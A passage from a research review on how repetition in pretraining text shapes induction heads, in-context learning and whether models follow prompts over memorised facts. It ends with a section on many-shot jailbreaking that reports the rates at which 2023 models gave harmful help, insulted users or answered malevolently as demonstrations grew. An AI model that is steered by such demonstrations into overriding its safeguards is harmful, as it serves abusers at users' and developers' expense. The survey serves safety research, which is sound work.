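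Heads also need more than repetition to form. In a further experiment with fully artificial languages, the prefix-matching measure detected no heads when the next token was independent of the current one, even with both rates at 0.9, though other measures showed some copying. Near the boundary, heads formed only in a language that, like natural language, had both Zipfian word frequencies and groups of words that behave alike, as nouns or verbs do.

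### Why repetition speeds up learning

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) worked out mathematically how repetition affects the time a network needs to learn where to attend. In their simplest task, each sequence is T random vectors with d entries each, and the correct output depends only on the last vector. The network must learn both which position matters and how to transform the vector there.

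At first, every position gets the same attention, 1/T, so the useful signal is weak. The network slowly begins to learn the transformation. That makes attention to the right position more useful, and the extra attention in turn speeds up learning of the transformation. The loss therefore hardly changes for a long time and then drops suddenly. The length of the flat period is roughly proportional to

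T · √d / B

where B is the number of times the relevant vector appears. With B copies, the relevant information starts with B times as much attention.

In a standard two-layer transformer, the flat period shrank in proportion to B^(−0.8), so doubling the number of copies shortened it by about 43%. The researchers also tested a task that an induction head can solve, in which the network sees a list of paired tokens, then the first member of one pair, and has to supply its partner. The network learned to do this up to four times sooner with repetition within the context, and up to twice as soon with some tokens used more often across the whole training set. Both figures come from tests on sequences without repetition.

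Too much repetition worsened results on those tests. If the relevant pair appears several times, the network can output the most frequent answer in the context. Chan and colleagues had blocked this shortcut by including a second repeated character. The shortcut would work in a many-shot prompt, so a network might follow a long run of demonstrations without using its induction heads much.

Unlike Zucchet and colleagues, Aoyama and colleagues found no clear effect on timing, possibly because the two groups varied repetition differently. Zucchet and colleagues multiplied the copies of the relevant item, while Aoyama and colleagues changed only how many windows contained any repetition. The two groups' results also differ on long contexts, which delayed the heads in the pairing task but made them form after fewer updates on real text. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context in the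 pairing task mainly adds distractors, while a longer window of real text also adds repetition and gives the model more tokens per update.

#### Three numbers that describe an induction head

Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, studied how data properties such as burstiness affect in-context learning, and proposed a model of induction-head formation with only three parameters. Muşat and colleagues later derived a three-parameter description from the training equations of a simplified transformer. They used lists of items and labels, with the network having to label a repeated item. They proved that training changes the weights in only 19 independent directions, however large the network is, and their experiments showed that just three of these matter:

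- **α** controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it.
- **β** controls how strongly the final item attends to the label whose item matches.
- **γ** controls how strongly the network outputs the label it has retrieved.

These are the three steps of the "Manuel Noriega" example. If any of them is missing, the other two have no effect, which helps explain why copying appears suddenly. When Muşat and colleagues let only these three parameters change, the head formed in much the same way. They also proved that the parameters grow in a fixed order and that the total time increases with the square of the context length.

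Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, added competition from memory. A fourth parameter, δ, links a token directly to its usual successor, such as "Turing" after "Alan". It grew first in their experiments because it needs only one step. From then on, training strengthens copying only where memory gives the wrong answer or none. Let f be the share of tokens too rare to memorize, and v the share of common tokens that have an unusual successor in the current document. The gradient, the push that training gives to the copying circuit, then falls to a fraction

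f + (1 − f) · v

of its former size. Burstiness works the other way. If the relevant pair appears b times among many irrelevant ones, the gradient is b times as large. With f and v both at 0.1, for example, memory reduces the gradient to 19% of its original size. If the two effects simply multiply, five occurrences of the pair would bring it back to 95%.

Bratulić and colleagues changed labels at random, which raises v and fits the stronger in-context learning they observed. However, the proofs assume an idealized transformer and concern how fast a copying circuit grows. A circuit that forms sooner may not have more influence in the finished model.

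### Function vector heads

The strongest objection to this account is that few-shot learning may not depend much on induction heads. For example, the correct answer after "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:" is "Nairobi", which isn't in the prompt, so a head that copies tokens can supply the format but not the answer.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as "give the capital", that other researchers extracted from certain heads. Adding it to a model's internal computation can make the model perform the task without useful demonstrations.

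To find the heads responsible, Yin and Steinhardt took prompts with ten demonstrations and shuffled the answers so the demonstrations no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The more this raised the probability of the correct answer, the higher the head's function vector score. They did this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights and took the top 2% of heads on each measure.

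In seven models, no head was both an induction head and a function vector head, and in the others the two groups overlapped by 5% to 15%. But function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads. When the researchers disabled heads without accounting for this relationship, both groups had an effect, and function vector heads had the larger one.

They then disabled induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, few-shot accuracy fell about as much as when they disabled random heads. Disabling function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads made the models much less accurate. The gap between the two effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

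This explains part of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in most of the larger models, though the difference shrank as models grew. Ordinary text repeats many names and phrases from earlier in the context, so copying helps predict it even if copying does little for a question with a new answer.

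Repetition could still matter indirectly. In the models whose training history Yin and Steinhardt examined, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads first behaved like induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise when the induction heads appeared, well before the function vector heads appeared.

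Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the more capable function vector heads develop from induction heads. If so, repetition in text would matter because it starts that development, even if the finished model seldom relies on literal copying. But some function vector heads never had high induction scores, and a head that switches roles may not have needed the earlier one. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still form.

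### Copying in many-shot prompts

Only the way of answering repeats in a many-shot prompt, but an induction head could still supply the beginning of the next answer. In the example with 100 questions answered in French, every answer follows the same marker, and many may open with the same word. Copying that word would start the next answer in French, and the model would probably continue in it. Olsson and colleagues also found that some induction heads match tokens that are similar but not identical. These heads might carry over an answer's language or style as well as its exact words.

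The effect of literal copying alone would probably level off early, because each demonstration adds irrelevant tokens as well as a match. As an invented example, suppose each demonstration has 100 tokens, including one match that attracts 100 times as much attention as any other token, and the rest of the prompt has 1,000 ordinary tokens. The matches then receive 8% of the head's attention after one demonstration, 33% after ten and 48% after a hundred, and can never receive much more than 50%. A sharper head would do better, but this one would gain little after the first few dozen demonstrations. If a prompt's effect keeps growing over hundreds of demonstrations, something else is probably contributing.

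One candidate is a circuit that uses the context to recognize a familiar source. Gibson and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from K different random processes, each with its own transition probabilities. The networks developed induction heads when K was large, but when K was small they developed a circuit that identified the process behind the sequence and recalled its probabilities from the weights. At intermediate values of K, they switched from induction heads to recall during training, in line with the results of Aswadi and colleagues.

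A language model might do something similar with a run of demonstrations, using them to identify a familiar kind of document from pretraining and continuing the text accordingly. More demonstrations would make the identification more certain. Many-shot override would then come more from the variety of documents in pretraining than from repetition within them. Gibson and colleagues varied the number of processes but not their burstiness, so their experiments can't separate the effects of variety and repetition.

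The evidence that copying circuits produce many-shot behavior is indirect. Induction heads let a model continue a pattern, and repetition in training text strengthens them. But Yin and Steinhardt's prompts had only ten demonstrations, and they tested base models, which had no trained disposition to override.

A more direct test would use a post-trained model and a hundred or more demonstrations that conflict with a harmless disposition, such as answering in English. Researchers could disable induction heads, function vector heads and random heads in turn and measure the NLL of a French answer each time. Even if disabling the induction heads made no difference, repetition might have helped the function vector heads form. Ruling that out would require changing the pretraining text, for instance by removing parallel structures.

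## Repetition in pretraining text and conflicts between memory and prompt

Repetition can teach small networks to copy from their context, but the experiments used handwritten characters and random tokens, which are very different from web pages. To test the same idea on language, researchers can either alter real text, which may change more than its repetition, or write artificial text, which may give results that don't carry over to real models.

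### Breaking the patterns in real text

Ordinary text contains few runs of questions and answers, so it isn't obvious how pretraining prepares a model to learn from demonstrations. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, proposed that models learn to do this from parallel structures, pairs of phrases in the same context window that follow a similar template. In their example, a medical text contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "Infant mortality in 2013".

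A search for repeated words would miss many of these pairs. Chen and colleagues instead gave GPT-2 a single training step on the earlier phrase and measured how much this improved its prediction of the later one. If w stands for the original weights and w′ for the weights after the step, then

strength = log p(x | c; w′) − log p(x | c; w)

where x is the last token of the later phrase and c is the short stretch of text before it. If practice on one phrase helps with the other, the two probably follow the same pattern. To save computing time, the researchers trained on 128 earlier phrases at once. The resulting scores correlated at 0.71 with the exact ones.

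They then replaced x with a random token in the strongest pairs and continued pretraining four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion weights, on the altered text. For comparison, they trained other copies on text with the same number of replacements in arbitrary places. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying a phrase, with 64 to 128 demonstrations in the prompt. Breaking the parallel structures cut accuracy above chance by 51% on average, while the arbitrary replacements cut it by 1.5%. The two groups did equally well after fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, so the models trained on the broken structures could still learn the tasks but had become worse at learning them from a prompt.

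Exact repetition explains only part of this. When Chen and colleagues left intact every pair that ended in the same two tokens, accuracy above chance still fell by 38%. On the copying task it fell by 82%, even though the text still contained every literal repetition. Looser patterns apparently also help a model learn to copy.

The damage was proportionally smaller in larger models. The margin above chance fell from 17.3 to 5.1 percentage points in the smallest model, a loss of about 70%, and from 38.7 to 24.0 points in the largest, a loss of about 38%. It isn't clear how much of the damage would remain in a model hundreds of times larger.

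Besides removing a pattern, a random token breaks it exactly where the context predicts how it will continue, so these models trained on text in which relying on a parallel was often a mistake. Chen and colleagues chose this method deliberately, because their models had to unlearn what they had already learned from ordinary text. The experiment shows that models lose in-context learning when patterns become unreliable. Testing whether they would fail to acquire it from text without such patterns would require pretraining from scratch. None of the nine tasks set the demonstrations against a trained behavior, so the results concern the ability to learn from demonstrations and don't show whether a model would follow them over its training.

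### Changing which documents share a window

Most pretraining pipelines fill each window by joining unrelated documents. Joining related documents instead increases repetition within the window without changing the corpus. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Pretraining*, did this with 235 million web pages, or 306 billion tokens. They linked each page to similar pages, then searched for an ordering that included every page once and kept neighboring pages as similar as possible. They split the ordered text into windows of 8,192 tokens and trained models with up to 7 billion weights on it.

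They also tried a simpler arrangement that put each page next to its closest matches. A page that resembled many others then appeared in many windows, so the model saw fewer different pages in the same amount of training. The table gives scores in percent:

| Test | Random pages | Related pages, each used once | Closest matches, pages reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification with 32 demonstrations | 66.0 | 71.3 | 61.8 |
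| TriviaQA from memory | 49.3 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| NQ-Swap | 39.6 | 45.8 | 42.1 |
| MemoTrap | 48.4 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

On the last two tests, a higher score means that the model more often followed the prompt rather than its memory. In NQ-Swap, the model is given a passage whose answer contradicts the usual one, and in MemoTrap, it is told to give a familiar saying an unfamiliar ending.

Grouping related pages and using each one once improved in-context learning and made the model defer more to the prompt, with little loss of memory. When pages were reused, the model learned less well from demonstrations than it did with random arrangement, but was more likely to follow the prompt when it conflicted with memory. Its memory was also much weaker. Deference can therefore rise because the model remembers less that conflicts with the prompt, even as it gets worse at using the prompt.

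Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, measured the burstiness of the packed windows directly. They trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 150 billion tokens. For each arrangement, they fitted Zipf's law to the token frequencies within a window. A lower exponent means that frequency falls more slowly with rank, as it does when a text keeps returning to its own less common words. These are the results for windows of 2,048 tokens:

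| Contents of a window | Zipf exponent | In-context accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 2.122 | 63.5 |
| Documents from one source, such as Wikipedia | 2.119 | 65.0 |
| Similar documents | 2.107 | 70.9 |
| Several documents, each hidden from the others | 2.119 | 70.5 |

In the first three rows, accuracy rises with burstiness. In the fourth row, the model could attend only to earlier tokens of the same document. Its windows had the same exponent as the single-source windows, but its accuracy was 5.5 points higher. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the apparent benefit of burstiness could come from fewer distractions. In a separate test, the models without this restriction gave about half their attention to an unrelated preceding document.

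The exponent is also a crude measure. It differs by less than 1% between the arrangements, it ignores where in the window the words occur, and copied passages can lower it too. Still, the comparison shows that in-context learning and memory can improve together. With windows of 8,192 tokens, blocking attention between documents raised in-context accuracy from 62.4% to 71.2% and the score on factual questions without a supporting passage from 8.0% to 11.0%.

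### Fifty thousand invented people

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote their own training text for *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, which let them control how often a fact recurred and how often its mentions disagreed. Neither packing study could control either. The researchers invented 50,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university and field of study. Five paragraphs about each person stated these facts in different words. A sixth paragraph and a set of test sentences used wording absent from that person's training text, so the network could not succeed just by remembering phrases.

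The researchers trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on two versions of this material. In the "Single" corpus, a document stated each person's facts only once. In the "Repeated" corpus, a document contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, with the six paragraphs in random order. Mixing people prevented the network from just copying the last city or university it had seen.

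During training, the researchers regularly ran three tests:

- **Memory:** the network completed a sentence about someone from the training data, with no other text in the prompt.
- **Context:** it completed a sentence about a new person after reading a paragraph about that person and two paragraphs about others.
- **Conflict:** it completed a sentence about someone from the training data after reading a paragraph with that person's facts changed. The researchers counted how often it gave the original fact and how often it gave the changed one.

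The network trained on the Single corpus learned the facts but not how to use a paragraph in the prompt, so it gave the original facts in the conflict test. The network trained on the Repeated corpus learned to do both, and learned to use the context first. It consistently followed the prompt in the conflict test, even though it had memorized the facts well. Without a prompt, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.998.

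#### Adding mistakes and rare people

To imitate the errors and contradictions in real documents, Kim and colleagues changed 1%, 5% or 10% of the facts in the first paragraph about a person and left the later paragraph correct. Even at 1%, the network followed the prompt in the conflict test early in training, but increasingly gave the original facts as its memory improved.

This came at a cost. By the end of training, the network could answer only 31.5% of questions about new people, even though the answers were in the prompt. The researchers suspected that it had stopped practicing, because it now knew everyone in the training data. They therefore made some people much more common than others, following Zipf's law with an exponent of 1. The table shows accuracy on new people at the end of training:

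| Facts changed in the first paragraph | Everyone equally common | Zipfian frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

When people appeared with Zipfian frequencies and 1% of facts were changed, the network came to rely on its memory for the most common 5% of people and continued to follow the prompt for the rarest 5%. With a weaker skew (an exponent of 0.5), the network still used context less as training went on, and with a stronger skew (an exponent of 2), most people were too rare for it to learn their facts.

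Zipfian frequencies did not produce this balance without changed facts. For people who appeared often in the training text, a network trained with Zipfian frequencies but no changed facts followed the prompt 69.5% of the time and its memory 19.5% of the time. With 1% of facts changed, it followed the prompt 1.75% of the time and its memory 97%. Kim and colleagues then doubled the output of the attention heads that contributed most to using the context, but the second network still followed the prompt only 17.5% of the time. Its preference for memory therefore did not depend on a slight difference in the strength of those heads.

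### Why repetition alone favors the prompt

A simple calculation shows why the Repeated corpus taught the network to distrust its own memory. Let p be the chance that the first mention of a fact is wrong, and e the chance that the network's memory of it is wrong. Suppose that the two disagree when the network has to predict the second mention, which is always correct. Ignoring cases in which both are wrong, the odds that memory is right are

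p(1 − e) : (1 − p)e

Memory is therefore the better guide whenever e is smaller than p. If the text never contradicts itself, p is 0 and memory is never the better guide, because any disagreement with the context must be an error in memory, however reliable memory is. Repetition in such text trains the network to copy but never includes a case where copying is wrong.

When p is 1%, memory becomes more reliable than the context once its error rate falls below 1%. For a rare person whose facts the network gets wrong 30% of the time, the odds still favor the context by about 42 to 1. This also explains why, as Kim and colleagues noticed, the network sometimes followed the prompt even when it had learned a rare person's facts. Following the prompt is sensible if the network's memory of such people is often wrong.

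The calculation doesn't explain why the network became so bad at answering questions about new people. An ideal predictor would use its memory for people it has memorized and the prompt for everyone else. But when everyone in the training data was equally common, the network eventually memorized them all, so it no longer needed the prompt during training. Late in training, its attention moved from the facts in the prompt to the person's name, even when the name was new. Rare people in the training data probably prevented this shift, because memory still wasn't enough to answer questions about them. Reliance on the prompt also faded in the long image experiments of Singh and colleagues.

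The conflict test used one contradicting paragraph, while a many-shot prompt can contain hundreds of consistent demonstrations. Under the same assumptions, agreement makes a large difference. If a network remembers a birth city, one of 200 possibilities, with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, and p is 1%, a single contradicting mention still leaves memory favored by about 100 to 1. If two mentions independently give the same different city, the odds favor the context by about 200 to 1, because two random mistakes would seldom match. Occasional contradictions in training could therefore protect a network against a single false statement but not against a consistent series. Kim and colleagues didn't test this, and errors in real text are often copied from one another, which would make agreement weaker evidence.

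### The same pattern in real models

To see whether language models follow a similar course, Kim and colleagues tested published checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of Pythia and Olmo, two families of open models. They asked the models for the capitals of countries. The prompts contained invented countries and capitals in the context test, and real countries with the wrong capitals in the conflict test.

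In both families, the ability to use the prompt appeared before reliable recall. During training, Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights first came to answer mostly from the prompt, then shifted toward memory. The larger models shifted further, probably because they had learned the capitals better. The largest Pythia model kept its ability to use information about invented countries, unlike the small network trained on text in which all people appeared equally often.

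This matches the experiments with invented people, but it can't show that repetition, mistakes and skew caused it. The models all trained on text with all three properties, and countries' capitals are among the most repeated facts on the web. Many other changes during pretraining could produce the same order of events.

Post-training then reversed the preference. Kim and colleagues compared the final base models with versions fine-tuned on Tulu, a collection of instructions and answers:

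| Model | Answer in the conflict test | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | True capital | 86.8% | 18.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Capital in the prompt | 5.3% | 77.7% |
| Olmo 7B | True capital | 55.1% | 21.4% |
| Olmo 7B | Capital in the prompt | 38.9% | 71.6% |

The researchers attribute this to instruction data that reward sticking to the supplied text. By contrast, Pandere and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models followed false claims about public figures less often than base models did. The two studies used different models, tuning data and prompts, so instruction tuning doesn't seem to have a fixed effect on how much models defer to the prompt.

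In a more controlled test, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their own networks for 500 steps on data about 1,000 people. Training without contradictions made a network that had relied mainly on its memory follow the prompt more. Training with contradictions had the opposite effect on a network that had relied mainly on the prompt, especially for facts it had learned well. A short round of post-training can therefore undo much of what a network learned in pretraining about whom or what to trust. At least for facts, developers can use it to adjust how much a network defers to the prompt without repeating pretraining.

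### Do longer windows weaken memory?

If a fact is already in the context, a model can predict its next mention without storing it. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, therefore asked whether training with more useful context leaves less knowledge in the weights. They called this possibility the Information Abundance Paradox.

The models had 20, 55, 259 or 750 million weights and were trained on Project Gutenberg books of at least 65,536 tokens. The training window ranged from 512 to 32,768 tokens, doubling each time. Each model was trained on 10 billion tokens in the same number of updates, so a longer window meant fewer windows per update.

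The tests used short inputs without supporting documents. On language understanding and multiple-choice questions, scores rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens and then fell. Prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192 tokens. The same rise and fall in scores appeared at all four model sizes and with two other ways of encoding token positions.

To check whether length itself was responsible, the researchers filled long windows with 512-token pieces of different books. The average loss then hardly changed as the windows grew. Both the early improvement and the later decline therefore depended on related text far back in the window.

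This still doesn't establish that the models stored less. In a 32,768-token window, only 1.6% of predictions have fewer than 512 tokens before them, compared with 25% in a 2,048-token window. Models trained on long windows may therefore have had too little training in predicting from short contexts. Consistent with this, the best window was longer for longer test passages. It was 512 tokens for Penn Treebank sentences, which average 28 tokens, and 8,192 for Wikipedia passages, which average 504. The stitched windows can't rule out this explanation, because each change of book also trains the model to predict with little relevant text.

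#### What the proposition proves

Uzunoglu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let τ be the task that generated the training data, and W the weights that result from training. The mutual information I(W; τ) measures how much the weights reveal about the task. For a context of size k and a limit ρ on the expected error, define

I_k(ρ) = the smallest I(W; τ) with which some predictor has an expected error of at most ρ

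The proposition states that for any larger context size m,

I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ)

A model with a longer context can ignore the extra text and make the same predictions as a model with a shorter context, using the same weights. It therefore never needs to store more in its weights than the shorter-context model to reach the same error.

This doesn't mean that the model will store less. The two sides can be equal, and they concern the minimum a model could store, which ordinary training doesn't search for. A model that could look up every capital in its context might learn the capitals anyway. Training also doesn't stop at a fixed error. A longer context may make a lower error possible, and reaching it could require more knowledge in the weights. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore describe the proposition as a statement about what is achievable.

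#### Fine-tuning with helpful context

Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the usefulness of the context more directly in their fine-tuning experiments. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on multiple-choice questions about health, economics, law and psychology, with eight sentences before each question. In one version, all eight sentences were about another field and didn't help answer the question. In another, all eight supported the correct answer, and a third version had four sentences of each kind.

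At test time, the sentences supported the correct answer, supported a wrong one, or were absent. These are the results for the largest model, in percent correct:

| Sentences at test | Before fine-tuning | Trained with irrelevant sentences | Trained with helpful sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 85.4 | 86.3 | 89.8 |
| None | 63.5 | 64.7 | 58.4 |
| Misleading | 36.9 | 43.0 | 28.5 |

Training with helpful sentences made the model better at using them but also more vulnerable to misleading ones. This vulnerability increased at all five model sizes. The training also lowered the model's accuracy without any sentences to below its original level. Adding eight irrelevant sentences at test time gave almost the same accuracy, 58.2%, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the drop.

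With misleading sentences, the two fine-tuned versions differ by 14.5 points. Comparing each with the original model shows that 6.1 of those points come from the version trained with irrelevant sentences, which had learned to ignore its context. The other 8.4 points are the harm done by training with helpful context.

The helpful sentences were always meant to support the correct answer, so relying on them rarely led to a wrong answer. The training resembled the Repeated corpus of Kim and colleagues in this respect and had a similar result. Mixing in a few misleading sentences might have prevented much of the harm, but Uzunoglu and colleagues didn't try this. Replacing half the helpful sentences with irrelevant ones made little difference to the largest model, which still answered only 30.2% of questions correctly when the context was misleading.

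To find where the change takes place, the researchers updated only the attention layers in some models and only the feed-forward layers in others. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, and earlier work links them to stored facts. The models with updated attention layers scored 5.9 to 12 points lower with misleading sentences and also scored higher with supporting ones.

One of the paper's smaller experiments comes closest to many-shot override. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained tiny transformers to apply fixed rules, such as flipping every bit in a string, with varying numbers of demonstrations in each training sequence. They then tested the networks on demonstrations that consistently followed a wrong rule. On operations with bits and letters, networks trained with more demonstrations per sequence were more easily misled. For the bit operations, this was still true when every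 test prompt contained 128 demonstrations.

The effect did not appear in digit-by-digit arithmetic, and on a simple cipher it appeared only with the longest training contexts. Uzunoglu and colleagues think that networks come to depend on the context when using it is simpler than learning the rule. As a rough measure of simplicity, they used average gradient size, which fell with more demonstrations only on the two affected tasks. This evidence for their explanation is indirect, but the exceptions show that useful context in training does not always make a network more likely to follow the context, even when the network sees a great deal of it.

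### Duplication and deduplication

Kim and colleagues warn that extensive deduplication and data balancing could impair a model's ability to combine its memory with its prompt. Their experiments give little support to the warning about deduplication, because they varied repetition within documents, whereas deduplication usually removes copies of whole documents.

Both corpora repeated a lot of text across documents. A full training run covered about a billion tokens, or roughly 21,000 per person, drawn from only five short paragraphs for each. Despite this repetition, the network trained on the Single corpus never learned to use its context. The network trained on the Repeated corpus did, because each document included a second, reworded paragraph. Removing duplicate documents would leave that paragraph in place.

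The warning is more convincing for methods that delete repeated lines or passages, because these can remove repetition inside a document. Deduplication might also make common facts less common by deleting copies of popular pages. The loss could be large if this evened out the frequencies enough, judging by the fall from 84.0% to 31.5% when Kim and colleagues made everyone equally common. Real deduplication wouldn't go nearly that far, because people write many different pages about popular subjects.

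#### The cost of exact copies

Keeping the copies has a price of its own. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained models with 34 to 344 million weights on filtered educational web pages. In every run with repetition, 90% of the tokens came from pages that appeared once and 10% from a smaller pool of repeated pages. If T is the total number of tokens and each page in the pool appears R times, the pool contains

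D = 0.1 · T/R

different tokens. Raising R therefore concentrates the same amount of repetition on fewer pages.

The damage was greatest at intermediate values of R. For the largest model, the worst case was about 155 copies of a pool of roughly 4.5 million tokens. The loss on new text was usually lower with fewer copies of a larger pool or more copies of a smaller one. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same kind of peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated examples, so it isn't specific to transformers. They explain it as a trade-off between fitting the repeated examples and generalizing to others. A tiny pool takes up little of the model's capacity, while with a very large pool the model gains less from memorizing each page.

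The largest increase in loss was only about 4%, but loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. To convert loss to compute, the researchers fitted a curve to the models trained without repetition. At its worst, the 344-million-weight model did only as well as a model trained on unrepeated text with 67% of the compute. If the model had simply learned nothing from the repeated tenth of its data, it would have wasted closer to 10% of its compute, so the copies seem to have made it worse. The exact figure is uncertain because the curve was fitted to only six models.

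The number of copies that did the most harm fell almost in proportion as models grew, from about 1,400 for the smallest model to 155 for the largest. Larger models may therefore be sensitive to levels of duplication that do little harm to small ones. The trend can't continue indefinitely, since it would eventually imply less than one copy.

These copies had almost nothing to do with repetition within a document. The researchers scattered them through the training data, so in the worst case for the largest model, successive copies of a page were about 44 million tokens apart on average. A model could learn from them only through its weights. Chudnovsky and colleagues measured loss on new text, not use of context, but they note that an earlier study by Hernandez and colleagues linked repeated data to weaker induction heads. If that holds more generally, removing duplicates could make a model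 better at copying from its prompt, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues fear.

#### Copies in the same window

Shi and colleagues grouped similar pages within a single window, but the most similar pages were often near-duplicates. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, perplexity on Wikipedia was 7.3 with the near-duplicates removed, 8.3 with them left in, and 8.2 with pages in random order. Grouping therefore helped only after removing the near-duplicates. The researchers suspected that the model was copying the earlier page.

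*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared training on exact copies with training on restatements. The team's AI research system, Qiushi Engine, trained small models to fill in missing words, using at most 10 million words of text. Some models saw passages followed by an exact copy, and others saw the same kind of passage followed by a shorter restatement. The test measured how much the original passage lowered the NLL of words that appeared in a restatement but not in the original.

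Training on exact copies reduced this benefit by 0.81 compared with seeing neither copies nor restatements, while training on restatements increased it by 0.80. Both effects mostly disappeared when the same two passages were in separate windows. Exact copies apparently taught the models to look for the same word again, which doesn't help when the answer uses a different word. These models were very small and filled in gaps using the text on both sides, so the result may not carry over to models that predict the next token.

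Many-shot prompts are more like restatements than copies, so deduplication that removes only exact copies would leave most of the relevant practice in the training text, and might strengthen it. To make a model less deferential to its prompt, a developer would have to change the text within documents. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that occasional contradictions could reduce deference more than removing repetition would, but contradictions also made their network worse at using information it had no other way of knowing.

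## How override grows with the number of demonstrations

Small networks can learn in training to follow a prompt rather than what they have memorized. To test whether prompts can also override trained dispositions in post-trained language models, researchers put tens or hundreds of demonstrations in a prompt and record how the answers change.

### What counts as many-shot override

To define many-shot override exactly, let b be the demonstrated behavior, q a new request, Dₙ a series of n demonstrations of b, and Tₙ other text of the same length that doesn't show b. The amount of override is then

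P(b | Dₙ, q) − P(b | Tₙ, q)

The definition applies when the model can show b, post-training has made a different behavior its default, and the prompt contains no request for b. The override is complete once b is more probable than the default.

If the prompt tells the model that answers in English by default to answer in French, a single sentence is enough, and the model is following an instruction. If the demonstrations teach it to translate into a language it hardly knows, hundreds may help, but this is ordinary many-shot learning because there is no trained default to override. If it starts mixing languages after 100,000 tokens of any text, it has a general problem with long prompts. Subtracting the second term removes this last effect, because it would also occur with Tₙ. Many experiments have measured only the first term, which has led to a dispute about what they show.

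### The first systematic experiments

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, studied override with up to 256 demonstrations. They tested five models: Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. All five date from 2023, so the rates say little about current systems. The researchers looked at three kinds of behavior:

- **Harmful help:** answering requests that the model should refuse, such as requests for help with deception.
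- **Malevolent traits:** giving the answer to a yes-or-no question that fits a trait such as psychopathy.
- **Insults:** insulting someone who has asked a harmless question, for example about cooking.

Their first measure was the share of harmful answers. To count these for the first behavior, they used a classifier that agreed with human labels 98% of the time. These are the percentages for Claude 2.0:

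| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Eight or fewer demonstrations had almost no effect, and the rates were still rising in the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. The other behaviors took fewer demonstrations to elicit. Claude 2.0 answered more than half of harmless questions with insults after about 8 demonstrations and more than 90% after 256. On the questions about psychopathy, all five models gave the malevolent answer close to 100% of the time after about 128 demonstrations.

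The insults are good evidence that the model was learning from the demonstrations. Merely losing track of a long prompt might lead a model to give a poor answer about cooking, but it wouldn't explain the rudeness. The topic of the demonstrations also mattered, which length alone wouldn't explain. Demonstrations about discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 help with deception, but demonstrations from a mixture of topics other than deception did.

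#### The power law

The second measure was the NLL of a given harmful answer, averaged over many questions. Anil and colleagues found that with n demonstrations, the average NLL closely followed

NLL(n) = C · n^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls, and K is the level it approaches as n grows. When K is 0, the curve is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes.

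The same kind of curve fitted results on six harmless tests of knowledge and reasoning, including TriviaQA. The researchers ran these tests on the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0. They saw the similarity as some evidence that override relies on the same mechanisms as other in-context learning. If so, it would be hard to remove override without damaging other in-context learning.

However, different mechanisms can produce a power law. In one simplified model that Anil and colleagues analyzed, an attention head gives n demonstrations equal weight and passes on their average. That average differs from its long-run value by a random error of about 1/√n. Positive and negative errors cancel to first order, which leaves a term proportional to the square of the error, or 1/n. The expected probability of the behavior therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of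 1. The tail of the Dirichlet formula for bursty text has the same exponent for a different reason, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence of its cause.

### How to read the curve

To find how many demonstrations bring the NLL down to a target L, solve the power law for n:

n = (C/(L − K))^(1/α)

Suppose that the behavior is a one-word answer, so that an NLL of 0.5 means a probability of about 61% and an NLL of 0.25 means about 78%. With K = 0 and invented values for C and α, the numbers are:

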